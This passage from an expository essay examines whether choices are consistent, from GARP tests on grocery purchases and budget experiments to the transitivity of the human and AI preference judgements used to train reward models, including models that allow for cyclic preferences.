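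Stockpiling could also explain some violations. Suppose a packet of coffee and a loaf of bread both cost 2, and a household spends 10 on five packets of coffee. The next week coffee falls to 1.80, but the household spends 10 on five loaves. These purchases violate GARP because the household could have bought the loaves in the first week and could have bought the coffee for only 9 in the second. But it may have bought bread because it still had coffee at home. GARP doesn't account for this because it treats purchases as if people consumed them straight away.

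Both teams added up purchases over roughly a month to limit this problem. When Dean and Martin used two-week periods instead, the average cost of removing violations tripled to 0.48 per cent of spending, and almost no household satisfied GARP. But the shorter periods also doubled the number of bundles from 24 to 48, and the households' consistency relative to random choosers changed little. The extra bundles probably explain much of the increase, so this comparison doesn't show how much stockpiling matters.

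Changing tastes may also cause violations. Echenique and colleagues tested this with purchases of ice cream, which people want more in summer. If seasonal tastes caused the violations, the money pumps should be larger between summer and winter than between two seasons with similar demand. They were smaller, averaging 1.52 per cent between summer and winter and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring.

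Echenique and colleagues take their results as support for stable preferences, but they note that shops tend to charge less for groceries when demand peaks. A household that buys more ice cream in July because of the heat will then look as if it is responding to the lower price, so its change in tastes won't produce a violation. We can also learn little from the test about changes that don't follow the calendar, such as a new diet or a new baby.

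The most convincing explanation seems to be that a household contains several people, like Ann and Bob, whose different tastes can make their combined purchases look inconsistent even if each person is consistent. For this case, economists have developed "collective" models, which allow any way of making decisions as long as nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. As Crawford and De Rock explain, testing these models means checking each member's consistency, but almost all surveys record only what the household bought as a whole.

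Combining different people's choices can make the data much less consistent. Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone, treating them as one shopper. Removing the violations then cost almost 12 per cent of spending, compared with about 8 per cent for a pool of random choosers. Analysed individually, the same 30 people were about as consistent as the rest of the sample. This is a serious concern for anyone who fits a single utility function to many people's choices, even if those people are similar in age and circumstances.

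Disagreements between family members don't seem to be the main source of violations, though. Dean and Martin found that households with a single head were less consistent than those with more than one, by 0.11 per cent of spending after adjusting for the budgets. Having several regular shoppers made no detectable difference. Smaller households also had larger money pumps in the Stanford Basket data. Perhaps couples shop with each other's tastes in mind, or larger households buy more varied baskets in which odd purchases average out.

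### Long records and short ones

As in the experiments, the number of choices strongly affects how many households fail. If each pair of bundles had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of conflicting, 7 per cent of households would have at least one violation over six periods, and 80 per cent would over 26 periods. The 80 per cent figure happens to match the share Echenique and colleagues found.

In longer purchase records, almost everyone violates consistency at least once. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* uses ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households, and all of them had cycles. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, expects violations in most datasets large enough to be useful. Researchers who want to learn about people's values from long records therefore can't simply discard everyone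 who violates consistency.

Surveys of household spending often have the opposite problem, because incomes usually vary much more than prices and the budget lines rarely cross. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford addressed this in British data by estimating how purchases of each good change with total spending. They used these estimates to predict what similar households would buy at comparable levels of spending under different years' prices, then tested the predictions for consistency. In the example where the shopper has 10 to spend on the first trip and 25 on the second, they would predict the second basket for a budget closer to 10, so that the lines cross again. This makes the test much more demanding, but it checks statistical predictions about similar households rather than any one household's actual choices.

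The Spanish panel that Beatty and Crawford used to illustrate predictive success was nationally representative and covered a broad range of goods, not just food. Broad coverage makes the test less dependent on separability, but it doesn't make the budgets cross. Dean and Martin found that random choosers also look close to rational, which they describe as consistent with the Spanish results. Crawford and De Rock add that predictive success isn't the only defensible way to combine the pass rate with the test's difficulty, although some adjustment is clearly necessary.

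Recent studies of scanner data do more than count violations. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared Chinese supermarket records with experimental choices, and Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, re-examined 480 of the Stanford Basket households to ask how much their tastes differ. Seror repeatedly drew small samples of each household's purchases and found that, on average, a single utility function could explain two households' samples together 99 per cent of the time.

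Seror attributes the near-perfect agreement between pairs of households to a lack of variation in their budgets. Two households could have quite different tastes, and a few purchases from each would almost never reveal it. Seror also sorted all the households into groups, requiring one utility function to fit everyone in a group, and any two households ended up together only 37 per cent of the time on average. Part of the drop comes from the sorting itself, since a conflict with a third household can separate two that are compatible.

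## Is a person's consistency stable across settings?

Researchers often treat a consistency score from one task as a sign of how well the same person decides elsewhere. Chen and colleagues note that economists have used such scores to help explain differences in wealth between people and in development between countries. By the same reasoning, a developer could give people a short budget test, then trust the values inferred from the everyday choices of those who did well. This works only if people who are more consistent in the test are also more consistent outside it.

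### The same shoppers in an experiment and a supermarket

Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a retail chain with more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. They found 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and 1,055 of them took part in an experiment at a nearby shop. Each participant faced the same 22 budgets and, for each one, chose from 11 listed ways to divide 100 tokens between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out.

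The researchers also built 24 monthly bundles from each person's purchase records. The two goods were meat and vegetables, measured in kilograms and priced at the average shelf price of the items the person bought.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 22 | 24 |
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| No GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Mean CCEI of simulated random choosers | 0.635 | 0.847 |
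| Random choice rejected at the 5% level | 77% | 23% |
| Random choice rejected at the 1% level | 68% | 5% |

(The last two rows use the permutation test.)

The mean scores are almost equal, but the supermarket score is weaker evidence of consistency because random choosers also scored well on those budgets. Chen and colleagues conclude that people choose more randomly in the supermarket. They may be right, but the permutation test is also less likely to identify consistent people when prices vary little, so the difference between 77 and 23 per cent probably reflects both how people chose and the budgets they faced.

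The scores in the two settings were unrelated. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put people in the same order, and close to 0 if knowing one order doesn't help predict the other. The rank correlation was −0.011 for the CCEI and between −0.01 and 0.05 for the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

Screening people with the experiment would not have helped identify those whose supermarket choices were distinguishable from random in this study. The permutation test rejected random choice in the supermarket for 22.5 per cent of the participants for whom it rejected random choice in the experiment, and for 23.1 per cent of the others.

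### Other tasks, other foods and other years

The experiment used gambles on a screen and the supermarket sold food in a shop, so the two differed in both goods and setting. *The consistency of rationality* (Zhou, 2022) registers a second experiment designed to find out why the scores didn't match. Another 302 customers made 22 choices in each of three tasks: dividing tokens between risky accounts, dividing tokens between themselves and a stranger, and spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes.

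Chen and colleagues also compared supermarket scores between different pairs of food categories for 822 customers (snacks and meat against vegetables and fruit, for example), and between different pairs of years for 938 customers.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk and giving | 0.41 |
| Risk and food | 0.31 |
| Giving and food | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different food categories | −0.05 to 0.17 |
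| Supermarket, different years | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Risk experiment and supermarket | −0.01 |

People who are more consistent in one experimental task therefore tend to be somewhat more consistent in another. Chen and colleagues calculated a similar correlation, 0.51, from another team's data on choices about risk and delayed payments. But shoppers' consistency in one pair of years is only weakly related to their consistency in another pair of years at the same supermarkets, even for the same two foods.

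The food task is a useful intermediate case because it was an experiment with prices from the range that the supermarkets had charged. The permutation test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level for 86 per cent of participants in the risk task, 79 per cent in the giving task and only 44 per cent in the food task. This suggests that the supermarket figure is low partly because realistic prices span a narrower range.

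### Why the scores might not match

Chen and colleagues consider several explanations, including that they may have got the supermarket budgets wrong, since they couldn't observe the budget each shopper had in mind. They tried assuming that everyone faced the same prices, looking only at pork and leafy vegetables, and using indices that allow for misread prices. The correlation with the experiment stayed close to zero each time, so no one of those errors is a likely explanation, though all the checks rely on the same purchase records.

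Shoppers' tastes may also vary with the circumstances. To test this, the researchers calculated each customer's CCEI for spring purchases, for autumn purchases and for both together. Combining any two sets of purchases can only lower the score, so they also combined two random groups of months as a baseline. The score dropped by 0.012 for spring and autumn and by 0.009 for the random groups. The differences were similarly small between meal times and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price purchases. These effects are probably real, but they are tiny compared with the average customer's shortfall of 0.054 from a perfect score.

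People seem to have learned during the experiment. The average CCEI was 0.967 for the first 11 choices and 0.981 for the last 11. When people did three tasks in a row, the correlation between their scores on the last two was also slightly higher (0.35) than the correlation between the first and either later one (0.28). With 302 people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Some of the agreement between tasks may come from habits people have with a particular kind of screen. About a quarter of participants chose near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 per cent also did it in the giving task, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A habit like this can raise a person's score in both tasks, but people can't easily use it in a supermarket, where they don't see their options in a row with a middle.

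The two settings may also call for different skills. Customers' CCEI scores in the supermarket were about 0.024 higher for every ten extra days a month they shopped, but their scores in the experiment were no higher. Participants who solved more visual puzzles were better at avoiding dominated gambles (those that are worse whatever a person's attitude to risk), but their supermarket scores were no higher. Chen and colleagues compare this to the distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which they build up through experience. They propose that consistency is a set of skills instead of a single ability. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the personal characteristics they measured explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores.

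### Does the same test give the same score twice?

Two scores can't agree with each other if neither agrees with itself. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this with eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

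ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance).

The intraclass correlation is 1 if each person's score stays the same every time, and 0 if the differences between people's scores are all noise. By a common convention, which Nitsch and colleagues follow, a value below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent.

In the researchers' own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend, and did each task twice. Most of the published datasets contain only one session per person, so the researchers split each person's choices in half and compared the halves.

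| Choices | Choices per score | Time between scores | ICC, CCEI | ICC, Houtman-Maks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, 53 people, three interfaces | 20 | Same session | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Giving, 148 people, three interfaces | 40 | Same session | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Giving, 97 of those 148 people | 40 | Same session | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Giving, the same 97 people | 80 | Five months | 0.51 | 0.53 |
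| Risk, Dutch panel | 12 | Same session | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Risk, Berkeley, 2007 | 25 | Same session | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Risk, 2019 | 54 | Same session | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Unknown probabilities, 2014 | 25 | Same session | 0.41 | – |
| Food, 2021 | 11 | Within three hours | 0.48 | 0.50 |

None of these values reaches the "good" range, which Nitsch and colleagues had set as their standard before running the experiment with 148 people. Some estimates are very imprecise, such as the 0.18 for the 2019 risk experiment, which has a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.49. But the overall pattern is clear. Waiting five months made little difference, so gradual changes in people's consistency don't explain the low values.

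People's consistency also varied with the interface. In the experiment with 148 people, each person saw the giving task as a graph, as a slider and as a list of five options. The ICC between their CCEI scores on these versions was about 0.4. Chen and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.41, between scores on risk and giving tasks shown on the same kind of screen. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but changing how a choice is displayed seems to affect people's scores about as much as changing what the choice is about.

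Scores on some tasks are even less repeatable. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* (Nitsch and Kalenscher, 2021), students picked which of five rotated cubes looked most like one they had memorized. Their consistency in one block of 20 choices essentially did not predict their consistency in the next. This is an extreme case, though, because the students' choices were no more consistent than random ones.

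### How much could noise hide?

Noise in two measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

Suppose the scores in the risk experiment had a reliability of 0.5, which is typical of the better results in the table. The supermarket scores had a correlation of about 0.15 from one pair of years to another, a rough measure of their reliability. Even if consistency were a single ability that people used equally in both settings, the observed correlation between the two scores would be only √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.27. The actual correlation was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.06. This makes a true correlation above roughly 0.2 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

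Chen and colleagues also calculated a stricter supermarket score, which requires people to buy more of both foods when they have more to spend and prices stay the same. This score was much more stable, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between pairs of years, so a link with the experiment should have shown up if there was one. But its correlation with the equivalent experimental score was −0.02, and by the same rough calculation, a true correlation much above 0.1 is unlikely. The scores' failure to match is therefore probably not due to noise, although noise does explain why the first comparison was so uninformative.

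### Too much error or too little difference?

The ICC can be low because people's scores fluctuate a lot or because people don't differ much from each other. Suppose each person's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and people's true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. In a more uniform group, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same test has an ICC of 0.2. The spread of scores differs at least this much between real groups. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, report standard deviations for the CCEI of 0.13 in the Dutch panel and 0.06 among Canadian students, for the participants whose choices they could fit with a standard model.

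Nitsch and colleagues think the main problem is that people differ too little for the scores to rank them. Most participants were highly consistent, and a person's earlier score predicted their later one only about half as accurately as the group average did. A person's own score is the worse guide whenever the ICC is below 0.5, which follows from the ICC's definition. The best guess combines a person's score with the group average. If the group average is 0.90, the ICC is 0.5 and someone scores 0.98, we should expect about 0.94 next time.

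To find out whether careless mistakes were responsible, Nitsch and colleagues had the 97 returning participants make two blocks of 40 choices, then let them revise ten randomly picked choices from each block. After the revisions, the average CCEI fell by 0.025 in one block and 0.013 in the other, and the ICC dropped from 0.52 to 0.44.

This counts against the idea that people would remove their contradictions on a second look, but the test was not very powerful. If a person's worst conflict involved two of the 40 choices, there was only a 44 per cent chance that the ten included at least one of them. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to look for mistakes. Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge that revisions did make people more consistent in an earlier study that used a different interface.

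They also argue that the error was small, because in tasks with at least 20 choices per score, a person's CCEI typically varied by about 15 per cent of its average. That is small for some purposes, but for someone who averages 0.90 it is about 0.13, enough to cross all the usual cut-offs. The differences between people seem small compared with the error.

A person's values can be stable even when their consistency scores are unreliable. *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability* reports an ICC of 0.81 for how often people picked the healthier of two foods, measured five times over two weeks. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports ICCs of 0.53 to 0.69 for how strongly people weighed rewards, punishments and effort, measured on two visits. People's preferences can differ widely and stay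 different over time, even if everyone is about equally consistent in choosing what they prefer.

A more repeatable score isn't necessarily a better measure of consistency, either. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi fitted a formula for risk attitudes to each person's choices and estimated how widely the choices scattered around its predictions. In a small Berkeley sample, estimates from odd and even rounds correlated at 0.75. But the scatter was larger for people whose tastes the formula described badly, even among 208 people with no detected inconsistency. The estimates may be stable partly because some people have stable tastes that the formula leaves out. The stricter supermarket score may be more stable for a similar reason.

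### How the link with wealth can still be real

In the Dutch panel, people with higher consistency scores tended to be wealthier. Each person's score is too noisy to be very informative on its own, but researchers can still detect a tendency across hundreds of households.

The ICC of 0.50 for the Dutch panel is the reliability of a score based on half of each person's 25 choices. A standard formula for doubling the length of a test gives a reliability of about 0.67 for the full score. If the true correlation between consistency and wealth were 0.20, measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.16. The margin of error would be about ±0.09 with the 517 households in the main comparison, so researchers would probably still find the link.

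But a correlation of 0.16 is of little use for judging individuals. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the probability that the more consistent of two people is also the wealthier is

1/2 + arcsin(0.16)/π,

or about 55 per cent, only slightly better than a coin flip. Noise also makes the results of small studies erratic. Nitsch and colleagues therefore recommend much larger samples, or experiments that deliberately make people differ more, for example by putting some of them under time pressure.

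Consistency scores from an experiment can also be related to wealth without being related to consistency in the supermarket. Deciding how much to save and where to invest it may be more like dividing tokens between risky accounts than like buying vegetables. In a revised version of their study, Chen and colleagues report that consistency in the experiment and consistency in the supermarket predict different things about consumer behaviour, which fits the idea that they measure different skills.

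## How consistent are the comparisons that train reward models?

People who choose consistently in one setting often don't in another, so budget experiments can't show whether annotators judge AI outputs consistently. These judgements also contain less information than purchases, because an annotator who prefers response A to response B rejects only B, while a buyer rejects everything else the budget could have bought. Without prices, the size of a contradiction is also hard to measure, so researchers mostly use frequencies instead, such as how often people prefer A when they face the same pair many times.

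### What consistency means when answers vary

Write P(A,B) for the probability that a person prefers A to B, and suppose that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 1/2 as well. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because under it the odds multiply:

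P(A,C)/P(C,A) = P(A,B)/P(B,A) × P(B,C)/P(C,B).

If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, so A must beat C about 84.5 per cent of the time.

Another condition applies to people who always have a consistent ranking in mind, but not always the same one. If A ranks above B 70 per cent of the time and B ranks above C 70 per cent of the time, both must be true at once at least 40 per cent of the time, and A then ranks above C. In general,

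P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1,

which is known as the triangle inequality.

| Condition | P(A,C) if the other two are 70% | P(A,C) if the other two are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | at least 40% | at least 80% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | at least 90% |
| Bradley-Terry | 84.5% | 98.8% |

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each response has a fixed score, that a person judging the responses adds a random amount to each score, and that the higher total wins. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the random amounts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) notes that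 every model of this type implies strong stochastic transitivity, whatever the distribution of the random amounts.

Sensible people can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose B is a copy of A with a typo added, and C is a very different answer that people like about as much as B. Suppose also that 99 per cent of people prefer A to B, and that they split evenly between B and C. Strong stochastic transitivity and Bradley-Terry then both require A to beat C at least 99 per cent of the time. But a typo would hardly affect how people compare two very different answers, so the real figure would be close to 50 per cent. A reward model can therefore misdescribe people whose judgements contain no contradictions.

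### Tversky's cycles

The best-known evidence that an individual's preferences can be circular comes from an experiment with five gambles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a), an 8/24 chance of $4.75 (b), and so on to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (e). The cards showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when the probabilities were close, but the better odds when they were far apart.

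Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. These eight judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student preferred a to b 75 per cent of the time, b to c 85, c to d 80 and d to e 85, but preferred e to a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant by Tversky's test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

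Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that these results are much weaker than they look. Tversky's statistical test was faulty, and a corrected version published in 1985 found only one significant violation. They also object to using weak stochastic transitivity. Their example is an academic who meets a student three days a week and always picks the meeting place closest to that day's classroom. Over time, she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two times out of three. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking on each day is consistent.

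Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality instead. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two more sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same student, violated the inequality significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. In simulations, the test detected an average of 76.6 per cent of randomly generated violations, so it should have found large cycles if they were common, though it could easily have missed small ones.

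This is reassuring about people's rationality, but less so about inferring their values. A person can satisfy the triangle inequality while using a different ranking every time. If a developer fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the academic's choices, all three meeting places would get the same score, and the model would give each option a 50% chance in every comparison. Adding the day of the week would make the predictions perfect. Her choices reveal a lot about what she wants, but a single score per option can't represent it.

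Later studies have found more cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report that newer, more accurate methods show significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for three of Tversky's eight students. They also summarize Bayesian analyses of four later experiments with similar gambles. These analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20 per cent of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter.

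Response times provide separate evidence on whether noise causes the cycles. People usually decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice. If noise caused the cycles, most of them should therefore include at least one slow decision. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two existing datasets on gambles. In one, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21 per cent of possible cycles, and every decision was fast in 54 per cent of those violations. In the other, they violated it in 15 per cent of possible cycles, and every decision was fast in 90 per cent of the violations.

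This simple count doesn't rule out someone like the academic, who might switch between rankings and still answer quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test meant to cover such people, and with it they still attributed a substantial proportion of the violations to real cycles. The second dataset comes from *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) had already objected in a commentary that this study labelled people intransitive using an index that wasn't based on a model of choice.

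Some gambles make cycles much more likely. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in probability and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. The paradox arises, for example, with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9; $1, $6 or $8; and $3, $5 or $7. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, and so does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, even though all three pay $5 on average.

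Researchers chose these gambles because they expected them to produce cycles, so the rates are probably higher than for most everyday choices. But the same mechanism could affect judgements about AI outputs. An annotator might pick the friendlier answer when the difference in accuracy is small, but the more accurate one when the difference is large. Given a long enough series of answers, each slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before, that annotator would prefer each answer to the previous one but prefer the first to the last, as Tversky's students did with gambles.

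### How many judgements does a test need?

Suppose an annotator flips a coin for every pair among n responses and judges each pair once. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of answers, and n! of them match some ranking. The probability of avoiding every cycle is therefore

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Responses | Judgements | Random answerers with no cycle | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
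| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 97.8% |

Fifteen judgements are enough for a good test of consistency if they cover every pair among the same six responses. Repeating questions also works well. Someone answering at random contradicts themselves on half of repeated pairs on average, so repeating five pairs would catch about 97 per cent of random answerers.

Training data rarely has either feature. Typically an annotator sees a prompt with two responses, judges them once, and moves on to another prompt. A preference between two poems can't conflict with a preference between two answers about tax, so the power stays at zero even after a thousand judgements. It is the same problem as with budget lines that never cross. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, chose to study two less common datasets for this reason,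 because the more widely used ones rarely ask the same person about the same output twice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model with a reward model.)

In some datasets, cycles are impossible by construction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. At least 95 per cent of them seem to come from a collection based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. That collection treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. The preferred comment always has the higher score, so these comparisons fit a ranking even if every voter was inconsistent.

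Cycle counts can also mislead when the data do allow cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues describe someone who ranks the numbers 0 to 101 from highest to lowest, except for one reversed pair. If the reversed pair is 0 and 2, the preferences contain one cycle. If it is 0 and 101, they contain 100. Either way, the person is one judgement away from a perfect ranking, and the Houtman-Maks index would score the two cases almost identically.

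### What agreement between annotators measures

Developers usually report how often two annotators give the same answer, which they can measure without asking either annotator to judge linked pairs. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, reports nearly 80 per cent agreement between human annotators on 300 samples, and gives a range of 60 to 75 per cent for comparison. Two people flipping coins would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent is only three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

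The other 20 per cent might be noise. If all annotators share one ranking and each judgement is independently wrong with probability e, two annotators disagree about a pair with probability 2e(1 − e). A single annotator who judges all three pairs among three responses produces a cycle half as often, with probability e(1 − e). Agreement of 80 per cent would therefore mean an error rate of about 11 per cent and cycles in 10 per cent of triples, compared with 25 per cent if every judgement were a coin flip.

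But annotators who never make mistakes and want different things could also agree 80 per cent of the time, and none of them would produce a cycle. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement reflected ambiguous wording or differences in values. To distinguish noise from differences in taste, developers could show each annotator the same pair twice. Annotators would disagree with themselves as often as with each other if the disagreement were all noise, and never if it were all taste.

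*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included such repeats, though it asked about similarity instead of preference. Annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, while the correlation between different annotators' ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. This suggests that much of the disagreement was between annotators, but one point is a lenient margin, since two random ratings on a five-point scale fall within a point of each other 52 per cent of the time.

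Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings of AI responses and harmful prompts were much less stable. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

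In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the equivalent figure was 36 per cent. That overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of these comparisons involved prompts that really differed in how harmful they were. Where the prompts meant the same thing, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30, but these results come from only three pairs of prompts.

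To find out what caused the instability, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given the same exchange very different scores. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. The greeting is an example of a non-attitude. In an example of the second category, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't imply that most annotations are meaningless.

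Scores may also be less stable than comparisons. A person might not know whether a greeting deserves a score of 50 or 100 but still easily tell that it is better than an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly between responses of clearly different quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They are more worried about judgements on political neutrality, emotional support and other subjects where values matter most.

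Annotators can be perfectly consistent and still judge different things. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each could pass every test of consistency with their own earlier answers. A reward model trained on both sets of answers would then average judgements of two different qualities.

AI judges can answer thousands of linked questions cheaply, so their cycle rates are easier to measure than people's. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, judging responses from two public datasets, made intransitive judgements in 10.8 per cent of cases. Jahan and colleagues' transitivity test is also a test of AI judges. Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and found that a single noisy ranking could not explain the cycles in their answers.

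None of this is direct evidence about people, because an AI judge may produce cycles that people wouldn't, or avoid cycles that they would. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the human rate. Developers who replace people with AI annotators can therefore get more consistent data without learning anything more about what people value.

### Cycles in pooled judgements

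Reward models normally learn from many annotators at once, and a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent. In Condorcet's paradox, three annotators with consistent rankings produce a cycle of two-to-one majorities, the same proportions as in the example of the academic's meeting places. A cycle in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent.

Majority cycles aren't very common when tastes vary at random. If each of three annotators is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. But if a different annotator judges each pair, as often happens in training data, each judgement comes from a separate random ranking. It is then equivalent to a coin flip, and cycles appear in 25 per cent of triples. The data from these annotators would look exactly like data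 from people answering at random, even if each annotator were perfectly consistent.

The absence of cycles in pooled data is also weak evidence that individuals choose consistently. If everyone chose by flipping a coin, the pooled rates would be close to 50 per cent for every pair. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores would fit those rates almost perfectly, even though about a quarter of each person's triples would be cycles.

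Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 pooled datasets from earlier studies and found only four significant violations of the triangle inequality. The pooled choices are therefore compatible with a population of consistent people, but this usually doesn't mean that everyone shares a ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The effective number of rankings was 2.57, where 1 means that a single ranking has all the weight. Because the answers are pooled, this could reflect different groups of people, individuals who change their minds, or both.

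### Models that allow for cycles

If the judgements contain cycles, developers can use a model that is able to represent them. The General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, write the strength of preference for response i over response j as

s(i,j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

where W is a matrix chosen so that s(i,j) = −s(j,i). A logistic function then turns s into a probability. In the simplest case, each vector is a point on a circle, and s(i,j) is the sine of the angle from i to j. Put A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70 per cent of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can do this.

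But the circle has trouble with a response that is simply better. To beat all three, a fourth response D would need A, B and C to lie within the half-circle that follows it, and three evenly spaced points never fit in a half-circle. Using longer vectors solves this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there are cycles with the same problem. Their own model adds an ordinary score for each response:

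s(i,j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ.

A high enough r lets D beat everything, while the second term represents the cycle.

The benefits so far look modest. Huang and colleagues report an improvement of 1.23 per cent on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, when they build on a small language model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks using only the Bradley-Terry model, and they credit better data. This suggests that cycles aren't the main obstacle to predicting human judgements. However, the benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses or the best of several, and representing cycles correctly helps little with that.

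A developer who has a model of cyclic preferences still has to decide what the AI system should say, since every response loses to some other response. Nash learning uses a solution from game theory. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the goal as a policy (a rule that gives each response a probability) that no other policy beats more than half the time. For Condorcet's three annotators, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

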